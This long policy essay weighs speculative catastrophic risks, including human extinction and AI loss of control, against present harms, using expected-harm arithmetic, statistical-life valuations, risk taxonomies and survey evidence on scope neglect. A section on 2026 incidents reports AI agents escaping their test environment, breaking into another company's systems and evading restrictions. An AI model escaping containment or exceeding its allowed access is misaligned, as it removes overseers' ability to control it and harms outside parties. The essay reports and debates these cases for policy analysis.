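# Should policy weigh speculative catastrophic risks differently from concrete present harms?

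## The choice between preventing a catastrophe and reducing harm now

Governments devote money and attention to harms that are already occurring, such as deaths from polluted air and road crashes. They also devote some to lowering the chance of catastrophes that have never occurred, such as human extinction. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts disagree about how to weigh the two. In this debate, a *present harm* is one already under way that people can observe and measure. A *speculative risk* is a possible harm with no direct precedent, whose probability rests on argument or judgement more than on observed frequencies. Some writers favour *direct comparison*, which weighs both by one measure, usually the harm that a policy is expected to prevent. Others favour *separate treatment*, which judges the two by different standards or keeps them in categories that officials do not trade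 off against each other.

### Two programmes for the same money

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A is certain to prevent 1,000 deaths this year. Programme B would lower the chance of an event that kills everyone on Earth in the next ten years from 1% to 0.99%.

Comparing the two programmes directly requires a common unit, usually *expected harm*, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over the possible outcomes. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.99% chance to 79.2 million. Programme B therefore prevents 800,000 expected deaths, 800 times as many as Programme A.

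"Expected" here means an average weighted by probability, so nobody running Programme B should predict that it will save 800,000 people. None of its three possible outcomes saves that number. There is a 99% chance that no extinction event comes in those ten years, with or without the programme, and a 0.99% chance that one comes despite it. In both cases the programme saves nobody. The remaining chance, one in 10,000, is that the programme prevents the extinction and saves everybody.

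| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the programme saves anyone | 100% | 0.01% |
| Lives saved if it does | 1,000 | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths prevented | 1,000 | 800,000 |

When choosing a policy, what matters is how much it would change the risk, though public argument about catastrophes is mostly about how probable they are. If the risk of extinction were 20% and no programme could lower it, spending on it would prevent no expected deaths. The same reasoning applies to ordinary mortality. The Regulatory Review's *New Recommendations for Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions* gives the average 40-year-old American a chance of about 19 in 10,000 of dying in the current year. A rule that lowers this to 18 in 10,000 is credited only with the reduction of 1 in 10,000. Programme B also lowers a risk by 1 in 10,000, from 100 in 10,000 to 99 in 10,000, but takes ten years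 to do so.

To compare such changes with their cost, American agencies price them using the *value of a statistical life*, the sum a government will spend on small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the idea in *Mortality Risk Valuation* with a group of 100,000 people, each willing to pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. EPA's Science Advisory Board applied the same arithmetic to the whole country. In a population of 310 million, lowering the average person's yearly risk of death by one in a million counts as saving 310 statistical lives.

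Agencies differ on the value of a statistical life. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of the analysis. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. A round $10 million is close enough for this example. At that value, Programme A is worth $10 billion. Programme B cuts risk by 1 in 10,000 over a decade, or about 1 in 100,000 a year, the same reduction as in EPA's illustration. If 8 billion people would each pay $100 a year for it, they would pay $8 trillion over the ten years.

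That total needs some caution because the $100 reflects American incomes. DOT raises its figure as real incomes rise, so people in poorer countries would presumably pay less. The prices are also based on choices about fairly ordinary dangers, such as whether to take a risky job or buy a smoke detector. In EPA's example, one fewer person in a group of 100,000 dies and the others carry on. It is an open question whether a price drawn from that situation fits Programme B's, where either everyone dies or nobody does.

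EPA adds that the figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. This distinction matters for Programme A too, because the number of deaths in the example is certain but the people who would die are unspecified. If the 1,000 beneficiaries are patients on a waiting list, they are *identified victims*, people known in advance to be the ones harmed. If 1,000 is the average number of deaths prevented by cleaner air in a large city, the beneficiaries are *statistical victims*, the expected number who would die among people who each face a small risk, as in Programme B.

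### Catastrophes, and how well anyone can know their probability

Programme B concerns extinction, the most extreme kind of catastrophe. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a *global catastrophe* as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. World population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so until then such an event would kill more than half of humanity. They follow the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an *existential catastrophe* as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization would qualify, but a disaster from which humanity recovered after many millennia would not, however many people it killed.

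Estimates for the same danger can differ greatly depending on which of the two definitions is used. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, fifty times as high. The US Congress defined the terms differently again in 2022. In the U.S. Code, "existential risk" covers only human extinction, while "global catastrophic risk" covers events that would significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide, with no minimum number of deaths.

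The 1% in the example is an assumption. Nobody can take a real figure directly from the historical record, because no global catastrophe on this scale has happened yet. Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on published estimates, which draw on near-misses, statistical models and trends in technology. They use Ord's figures for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and assume that the risk is the same in every decade. This gives a chance of about 1.85% that one of these causes a global catastrophe in the next ten years. They concede that the inputs involve hard judgement calls, but argue that they need not be exact, because it is often enough for a risk to exceed some low value.

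Other analysts doubt that any single figure deserves this much trust. *Deep uncertainty*, or Knightian uncertainty, is a situation in which no single probability can be justified. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) traces how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, came to work with the idea. The panel says deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how a system works, what probabilities to attach to its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. Some disciplines define risk narrowly as probability multiplied by consequences. The panel treats that as a special case and also uses "risk" where one or both of those numbers are missing or disputed.

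Familiar dangers can also involve deep uncertainty. Climate scientists can project average global temperature far better than extreme rainfall in a particular river basin, but a local flood planner needs the rainfall projection.

Suppose the ten-year risk of extinction is 0.001% instead of 1%, and Programme B still removes one hundredth of it. Programme B then prevents 800 expected deaths, fewer than Programme A. Two officials who agree on method will therefore fund different programmes if one believes the higher figure and the other the lower. An official who thinks neither figure is defensible cannot calculate how many expected deaths Programme B would prevent.

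### The two positions

Supporters of direct comparison argue that an extinction event would kill the same people whom road crashes and polluted air endanger now, and that a death is just as great a loss when its cause is rare. They measure a policy's benefit by the harm it prevents. A catastrophe's low probability already reduces its expected harm, so an analyst who discounts it again for being speculative counts the same doubt twice. On this view, sorting dangers into kinds mostly lets people stop calculating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes roughly this complaint when he says that talk of extinction enters a "separate magisterium". Shulman and Thornley add that governments already use cost-benefit analysis, so they could apply it to catastrophes without first adopting a new moral theory.

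Defenders of separate treatment answer that the two numbers should not count equally. An official can check afterwards whether Programme A saved its 1,000 people, but nobody will be able to check whether Programme B worked, because almost everyone would have predicted ten years without an extinction event either way. Defenders also argue that people who die this year because the money went elsewhere are owed a better reason than someone's estimate of a probability. Public attention is limited as well. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan (2023) argue that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. They ask why anyone should trust a society to handle the risks of future AI if it will not address the harms already present, though they still want precautions against future dangers. Brookings' *Are AI existential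 risks real* (2025) similarly argues that policymakers and researchers with limited resources should give most of their time to the more urgent harms of AI, although they will eventually have to address the extreme risks.

Treating speculative risks and present harms separately does not settle which programme a government should fund. It could set extinction aside as too speculative. Michael Vermeer, a specialist in the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, tells the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that forecasts of extinction by AI are better understood as "prophecies", because each depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test. If officials ignored all such forecasts when setting the budget, they would choose Programme A even if Programme B eliminated the entire 1% risk and with it 80 million expected deaths.

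Or the government might treat extinction as worse than any number of ordinary deaths. It would then choose Programme B even if the programme lowered the chance of extinction by only one in a trillion, which amounts to preventing less than a hundredth of one expected death. Neither rule takes into account how much each programme achieves.

Some longtermists, people particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, reach nearly the same ranking without creating a separate category, by counting the generations who would never exist after an extinction as part of the loss. They still compare the catastrophe directly with present harms, but the loss becomes so large that hardly anything in the present can outweigh it. Shulman and Thornley say that this argument "overshoots" because a government that followed it would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions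 in risk, which voters would not accept. They base their own proposal on ordinary cost-benefit analysis and the interests of people now alive.

Comparing the two kinds of danger directly does not always favour the same one either, as the 0.001% risk showed. Many proposals for treating them separately are milder than a ban or an absolute priority. For example, a legislature can reserve a budget for each kind of danger, or ask for stronger evidence before it acts on one of them.

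### Where the dispute has been fought

Nuclear war raised these problems long before AI did. No large nuclear exchange has ever happened, so analysts reason from close calls such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. In a 2008 estimate cited by Shulman and Thornley, the engineer Martin Hellman put the yearly risk of a US-Russia war arising from such a crisis at between 0.02% and 0.5%, a 25-fold range.

Climate researchers argued about whether to state probabilities at all. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a set of emissions scenarios in 2000, it came under pressure to say which was the most likely. It refused, arguing that any such figure would mislead. Its 2001 assessment sorted climate risks into five "reasons for concern", including extreme weather and large one-off events, without combining them into a single measure.

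COVID-19 turned pandemics from a speculative risk into one people had experienced, but no engineered pathogen has ever killed billions. By December 2022, Congress had included severe pandemics in the same definition as nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies.

AI became the main subject of this debate in the spring of 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody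 from Meta's leadership.

The AI extinction statement compares extinction with other potential disasters and does not mention present harms, but the texts around it do. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the statement's preamble, which refers to a broad range of "important and urgent risks from AI" and says people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it crucial to address the damage people already feel. Hinton ranked the risks more bluntly, in a remark quoted in Olle Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He judged the replacement of humans by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but insisted that bias and discrimination need urgent attention now.

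Lazar, Howard and Narayanan published their reply on the same day as the statement. Häggström describes a surge of similar complaints that year, including a *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". International AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 emphasized safety, according to Brookings, but policymakers at the 2025 Paris summit turned away from existential risk.

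The argument resumed in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as reported in The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Critics answered within days. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepted in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI carries many real risks, but wrote that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. The Los Angeles Times column with Vermeer's remark complained that such warnings distract from job losses and environmental damage from data centres. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objected more to how the industry had framed the debate than to any probability of catastrophe. Jacobin contrasted speculative and present harm in its headline, *AI Destruction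 Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026).

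## What makes a risk speculative and a harm concrete

People call a danger speculative for at least six different reasons, and one reason can apply to a danger when the others don't. Public arguments about AI nonetheless tend to treat "speculative" and "concrete" as two ends of a single scale.

### Six properties

A harm has a *low probability* when its chance of happening within a stated period falls below a stated threshold, say 1 in 1,000 over ten years. The period matters as much as the threshold. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so an impact has about a 1 in 10 million chance of happening in the next decade but is almost certain over the next billion years.

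A harm has an *unknown probability* when there is deep uncertainty about the chance that it occurs. Critics of a catastrophe forecast often say both that the event is extremely improbable and that nobody can estimate its probability, but these claims are hard to reconcile. An analyst may be able to defend an upper limit, such as "less than 1 in 1,000", without defending an exact figure, but the limit also needs evidence.

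An *unobserved causal mechanism* is a chain of events from cause to harm that nobody has seen completed, even on a smaller scale. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, so their blast and radiation are well documented, but nobody has observed smoke from a hundred burning cities darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

*Distance in time* is the delay between a decision and the earliest date at which the harm could begin. It is separate from low probability, though the two are easily confused. An unlikely asteroid strike could happen next year, whereas a leak from a nuclear waste store might be quite likely but still thousands of years away.

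The remaining two properties concern the people harmed. They may be *statistical victims*, whom nobody can name beforehand. They may also be *victims who do not yet exist* when the decision is made, such as those who will live beside the leaking waste store. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be the victim of never being born.

### Four hard cases

Four dangers show how independently these properties vary. One is a loss of control over AI. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines this as a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own.

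| | Large asteroid impact | Air pollution deaths | Engineered pandemic | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Unknown probability | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unobserved mechanism | No | No | No, but only seen in pieces | Yes, in its last steps |
| Distant in time | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Statistical victims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
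| Victims who do not yet exist | Only if humanity dies out | Few | Only if humanity dies out | If it comes late, or humanity dies out |

A risk can be speculative in one sense but not in others. A catastrophic asteroid impact is speculative in the sense that no one has ever witnessed one. Yet astronomers can use craters and telescope surveys to estimate how often such impacts occur, and they understand what one would do.

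Air pollution is the standard example of a present harm, but epidemiologists can rarely identify the people it kills. They estimate the number of deaths by comparing death rates in more and less polluted places. Suppose dirty air kills 5,000 people a year in a city of 10 million. The total is close to certain, but each resident's annual chance of dying this way is about 1 in 2,000. Anyone who gives present harms priority because their victims can be identified must therefore group air pollution with asteroid impacts.

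People have seen every step of an engineered pandemic, though never in sequence. Laboratories alter pathogens, and the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, according to Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Any estimate of the probability is hard to justify because it depends on whether someone will have both the skill and the desire to cause such a pandemic, and past frequencies are a poor guide while the tools keep improving. A loss of control over AI is harder still to assess because nobody has observed its final steps, in which a system prevents people from stopping it. Experts also disagree about how soon any system could do that.

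The six properties do not include the size of a harm, though people often confuse "catastrophic" with "speculative". Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example. Air pollution kills that many people every year, so by Chin's figure a well-documented present harm is also a catastrophe. Its death toll falls far short of the 5 billion that Shulman and Thornley require for a catastrophe.

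### Attempts to draw the line

AI researchers long divided their subject into "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers used the two labels for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain and well understood they are, and how extreme they could be. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how capable the AI is, so the two categories were not opposites.

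Separating the dimensions shows combinations that are easy to miss when using the labels alone. For example, an algorithm already in use may entrench an inequality for generations, so a current technology can have a long-term effect. The separation also clears up some disagreements. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. The researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon.

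Prunkl and Whittlestone treat all four dimensions as matters of degree, so their scheme does not give officials a cut-off or a ranking. Their "certainty" dimension combines two of the six properties, how well a harm's mechanism is understood and whether its probability is known. These can differ, as with the engineered pandemic, which has a well-understood mechanism but an unknown probability. Prunkl and Whittlestone also discuss whether people alive today have a special claim to help and whether the worst-off should come first, but as motives behind researchers' priorities, not as ways to sort harms.

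Labels based on time also go out of date. Häggström notes that the most ambitious forecast of 2020 put the median arrival of transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. He proposes dropping the term "long-term" for such events because it invites confusion. An AI takeover could move from the long-term category to the near-term one just because experts revised a date, even if nobody had observed any more of how it would happen. A government would still need to know the date, because it determines how long officials can study a problem before acting.

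Risks can also be sorted by evidence. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) classes job losses, the amplification of bias and the concentration of power as "observable" risks. The "speculative" risks are superintelligence with goals that conflict with people's, and AI that keeps improving itself. El Louadi wants governments to act on the observable risks at once and regards the speculative ones as a distraction. This scheme has the advantage that new evidence can move a risk from one class to the other.

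But the observable class also contains some speculation. El Louadi's "current impact" entry for job losses is more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is a forecast. The speculative entries read "none observed", a judgement from November 2025 that the AI incidents of the following year have put in question. And human extinction could never move up such a ranking in time to help anyone, because nobody would be alive to observe it.

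Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) built *ASTRA*, a taxonomy of AI risks in India, from cases in digital public services, mainly in education and lending, which they grouped into 37 classes. In one case, credit models learn from the histories of upper-caste city dwellers and so reproduce caste exclusion. The taxonomy leaves out six dangers as speculative in India's present circumstances. These include superintelligence that escapes human oversight, but also economy-wide job losses and the concentration of data and computing power in a few foreign countries.

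El Louadi therefore treats as observable two of the harms that the Indian taxonomy excludes as speculative. They disagree mostly about what has to be observed. El Louadi considers it enough that four firms control 90% of computing power, while Aggarwal and colleagues would include such concentration only where it causes a visible safety incident in a particular Indian system.

The Indian rule suits an auditor, who needs a specific failure to look for. It would work badly for a finance ministry, which would have to prepare for mass unemployment before anyone could verify it. Aggarwal and colleagues say that the excluded dangers merit serious inquiry. They also argue that the probability of an AI failure often can't be estimated, but that its severity "can, and must, be rigorously assessed". Applying that principle consistently would bring back most of the six excluded dangers.

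A third way to sort risks is by which institutions could respond. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined national AI strategies and 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union. They call a risk "proximate" if it arises from existing systems and a country can partly manage it with its own regulation, as with disinformation or biased algorithms. "Structural" risks, such as the concentration of AI-enabled power, develop over longer periods and need international action. Where the documents discuss safety at all, they concentrate overwhelmingly on proximate risks. The distinction is practical, but the structural category groups the concentration of power, which is already under way, with advanced AI that has harmful goals, for which the evidence is quite different.

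Chin rates each AI risk on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether it involves one agent or several, rather than sorting risks into speculative and concrete. Chin then maps a path from the source of danger to the damage, because people describe AI catastrophes vaguely, without explaining the steps that lead from today's systems to disaster. A regulator can look along the path for a step to block. However, none of the seven dimensions measures probability, and a detailed path can make a catastrophe seem more likely than it is, because each extra step makes the story more vivid while lowering the chance that events follow exactly that course.

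### Present harms that could become catastrophes

Most of these schemes put each danger in a single category. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that harms in the "present" category may add up to a catastrophe in the other category. In the usual account, which she calls *decisive*, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. In her *accumulative* account, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

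Kasirzadeh sets her main example in 2040. Disinformation has made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust in institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people who no longer know what to believe take to the streets. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. If this could happen, she argues, treating social and existential risks as separate categories is "epistemically unsound".

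Each part of this scenario has some precedent, but the parts have never occurred together. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that today's world is far more tightly connected. Her example is COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but weak evidence of permanent collapse, because those economies recovered.

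In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological objection that also concerns recovery. The feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only ever makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh's general model allows for local recoveries, but in the scenario people slide towards disaster without organizing any serious opposition. Real societies notice harmful trends and can slow or reverse them through protests, new laws and refusals to use a technology. Jedlička does not find this wholly reassuring, because the fight over AI could itself cause a major social rupture.

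Even a weak accumulative effect would matter in a direct comparison. Suppose Programme A, besides preventing its 1,000 deaths, made society more resilient and so lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million. With 8 billion people alive, that would prevent another 800 expected deaths and nearly double the programme's value. Nobody has measured such an effect, and Kasirzadeh leaves quantifying accumulative risk to future research.

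Accumulative harms may also attract less notice than they deserve, even when they are already present. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that people can easily imagine and discuss a single catastrophic event, whereas harm from millions of everyday interactions with AI may never produce an obvious crisis.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. Reports of other agents evading their restrictions followed. The immediate damage was limited, but observers quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) called the break-in the first real case of lost control.

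In KSAT's *AI models' breakout from human control brings a told-you-so moment* (2026), Nate Soares, co-author of a book that predicts human extinction from superhuman AI, sees the attack as a "warning shot". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, answers that the skills behind such attacks also help defenders, and that stories about dangerous models make the models sound powerful to investors. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports a more qualified view from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The two accept that companies neglected basic controls more than they had expected, but argue that the agents were still working on tasks people had given them and that people could still intervene.

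In these incidents, people observed the early part of a mechanism that had been hypothetical. How much the incidents should raise an estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on how surprising they would be if no catastrophe were coming. Someone who already expected capable agents to escape through careless security learns little from them about whether later systems will resist being shut down. Agents that repeatedly defeated serious attempts to contain them would be much stronger evidence. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, since the panel warned in an earlier report, covered in Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, that research was struggling to keep pace with the technology.

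### Which properties could justify different treatment

A low probability already reduces a danger's expected harm, so it would justify separate treatment only if a government may ignore dangers below some threshold of probability. An unknown probability is a harder problem, because a government can't calculate expected harm without knowing the probability.

If no one has observed the mechanism behind a catastrophe, officials will struggle to tell whether a programme would prevent it, but they have no reason to care less about the people in danger. Delay also matters for a practical reason. A death in thirty years is as final as a death tomorrow, but researchers may have time to find a cheaper or more reliable remedy, unless the remedy itself takes thirty years to build.

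Whether victims are identifiable and whether they already exist could matter morally in themselves. Contractualists, who hold that a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects, have reason to consider the strength of each individual's claim before adding up the total. If that favours identified victims, it gives no priority to the unknown people whom polluted air will kill. Whether victims must already exist to count matters most for extinction, because it determines whether the loss includes future generations.

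## The argument for direct comparison

Supporters of direct comparison think that most of the properties that lead people to call a danger "speculative" or "concrete" should not affect how much it counts. Their argument has three premises, followed by a conclusion:

1. Policies against speculative risks and policies against present harms draw on the same money, staff and legislative time.
2. An uncertain harm counts for less than a certain one only in proportion to its probability.
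3. Apart from its size and its probability, no feature of a harm changes its weight.
4. So a government should put its resources where they prevent the most expected harm.

### Objections to each premise

The main objection to premise 1 is that the two kinds of policy compete only if nobody looks for money elsewhere. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling (2002) makes this objection to a well-known study of American safety spending. The study looked only at moving money between programmes that save lives, and did not examine whether the money that subsidizes tobacco would do more good helping people to stop smoking. But a government that ended the subsidy would still have to decide which programme should get the money, and cutting a subsidy would not give a parliament more sitting days.

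Under Premise 2, officials multiply by a probability, which helps only if that probability is reasonably accurate. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky 2008) describes an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or higher, they were right 90% of the time, which would have justified odds of only nine to one. If experts are even roughly this overconfident, a catastrophe that they put at one in a million could be far more likely. People who are nearly certain that a catastrophe is coming may be overconfident too.

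Critics of premise 3 think that some further feature matters. Suppose a company knowingly poisons ten people, and a landslide kills ten others. Many people would say that the government had a stronger duty to stop the company than to prevent the landslide deaths, although the death toll is the same. Others give extra weight to victims who are already suffering, or whom officials could name. Some critics instead give extra weight to extinction risks, because they think the end of humanity would be worse than eight billion separate deaths.

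Analysts who favour direct comparison often break premise 3 themselves when they discount the future, because discounting lets distance in time change the weight of a life. The study that Heinzerling criticizes reduced the value of a saved year of life by 5% for each year of delay. At that rate, a billion deaths in 500 years count for less than one death today. Discounting makes sense for money, which can earn interest, but Heinzerling objects that nobody can put a life in the bank.

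Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because it follows only if the government aims to minimize total harm. Suppose an ambulance service costs ten times as much per life saved in a remote district as in a city. A government that only minimized harm would close the remote service first, while one that owed every citizen some minimum of protection would keep it open, even while agreeing that a death in the city is just as bad.

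Most of the dispute is about premise 3. The objections about subsidies and remote districts apply equally to a choice between two present harms, such as road deaths and polluted air, so they give no reason to treat speculative risks separately. Doubts about probabilities do apply specifically to speculative risks, but they concern what officials can know, not whose deaths matter. Anyone who believes present victims come first even when the probabilities are known has to deny premise 3.

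### Whether extinction changes how people think

Supporters of direct comparison also try to explain why so many people sort dangers into kinds. Yudkowsky suspects that disasters far larger than any in history trigger "a different mode of thinking". People who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris can calmly discuss human extinction, although it would kill everyone in Paris too. In this mode, they no longer treat the deaths as bad or expect a detailed prediction to require expertise. He calls this a "separate magisterium". A magisterium is a domain with its own teaching authority, usually a religious one.

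Yudkowsky presents this as an anecdotal observation, because psychologists had not yet run experiments on extinction. He does describe experiments on *scope neglect*, people's tendency to value a benefit nearly the same whatever its size. In the best-known experiment, researchers told three groups of people that migrating birds drown every year in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how large a tax rise they would accept to pay for protective nets.

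| Birds saved each year | Average tax rise accepted |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

On average, people said they would pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. The usual explanation is that they picture one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and their answer reflects how that image makes them feel.

People respond similarly when human lives are at stake. In a survey about chlorinated drinking water, researchers raised the stated risk from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, a factor of about 600. The amount respondents would pay to avoid the risk rose from $3.78 to $15.23, a factor of about four. Economists who use such surveys dispute how general the effect is. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* concedes that surveys can produce the effect but questions whether they usually do.

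Even if scope neglect is universal, it is an error about large numbers in general, not extinction in particular. Drowned birds and contaminated tap water are ordinary present harms, and someone prone to the error would also undervalue relieving a famine compared with rescuing a trapped miner. Scope neglect would make extinction feel only slightly worse than a smaller disaster, whereas Yudkowsky claims that people put extinction in a separate category. Only experiments about extinction could test that claim.

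In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people in Britain to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. About 83% ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked this group which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to extinction. Only 23% chose the step to extinction.

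Those answers are close to what a direct comparison would give if it counted only people now alive, since four times as many of them die in the first step as in the second. The proportion who chose the step to extinction rose to 50% when the researchers reminded participants that survivors could rebuild and go on to a long future, and to 77% when they described that future as a utopia. In an American sample, the figures were 19% without prompting, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the description of a utopia.

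People's priorities are harder to reconcile with direct comparison. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American in one survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought the chance would have to be 30% for reducing it to be society's top priority. When the question mentioned no other issue, 63% of the same sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority". Another group, asked to rank eight issues, placed it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

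Coleman and colleagues then tried to shift these priorities. They first asked some participants to consider a danger that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and to say how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. They then asked the same question about extinction. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Proportional reasoning would lower it much further, because extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people. Someone who required a 50% chance for the city should require only about 0.006% for the world. Yet even the participants who lowered their threshold gave extinction no more priority over present problems such as healthcare and homelessness. In another experiment, a short course in calculating expected values made no difference.

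As one explanation, Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed. But the untreated groups in their two experiments gave quite different answers on the same scale, which ran from −3 (strongly favour the present problem) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk). They averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. Something about the samples or the questionnaires shifted answers from one side of the scale to the other, which the arithmetic had not done.

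The respondents also may not have been making a mistake. They may have doubted that governments could do much about extinction at a reasonable cost. They may also have thought that people suffering now should come first, a view that Coleman and colleagues did not examine closely. A respondent who holds that view rejects premise 3, which is not an error in arithmetic. Yudkowsky himself warns against accusing opponents of bias before showing that they have the facts wrong. Scope neglect is a good reason to calculate rather than trust a first reaction to a large number, but it does not refute someone who has done the calculation and still gives present victims priority.

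### What inconsistency costs

Supporters of direct comparison also make an argument that does not depend on psychology. If the government spends more per life saved in one budget than in another, it can save more lives by moving money from the first to the second.

Suppose the last $50 million in a transport ministry's budget saves 25 lives, and the last $50 million in an environment ministry's budget saves one. Their spending implicitly values a life at $2 million in transport and $50 million in environment. Moving $50 million from environment to transport would save 25 lives and lose one, so 24 more people would survive for the same total spending. The government can keep moving money until transport runs out of cheap ways to save lives and saving one more life costs the same in both ministries.

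The calculation works the same way if one budget is for catastrophes. Suppose $50 million spent on asteroid detection prevents five expected deaths. The government should then take money from the environment ministry to pay for detection, but not from the transport ministry.

Real prices differ by even more than in this example. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tengs, Adams and colleagues collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States and calculated the cost of each per *life-year*, meaning one extra year of life for one person. The median cost per life-year was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances.

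Tammy Tengs and John Graham, the head of the Harvard centre where the research took place, then asked what the country was losing as a result. They had national figures for 185 of the measures. In a 1997 report for the NCPA, an American think tank, Tengs estimates that these measures together cost $21.4 billion a year and save 592,000 life-years. The same money spent on the most cost-effective measures would save 1,230,000 life-years. Tengs and Graham estimate that the difference amounts to about 60,000 lives a year.

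Two of the measures show where such a gain could come from. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease and treating those who had it cost $236 per life-year, but a fifth of these babies went unscreened. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per life-year, so $45,000 spent there bought about three days of life. Tengs calculates that moving $45,000 from the phosphorus controls to screening would cover the remaining babies and add 192 life-years.

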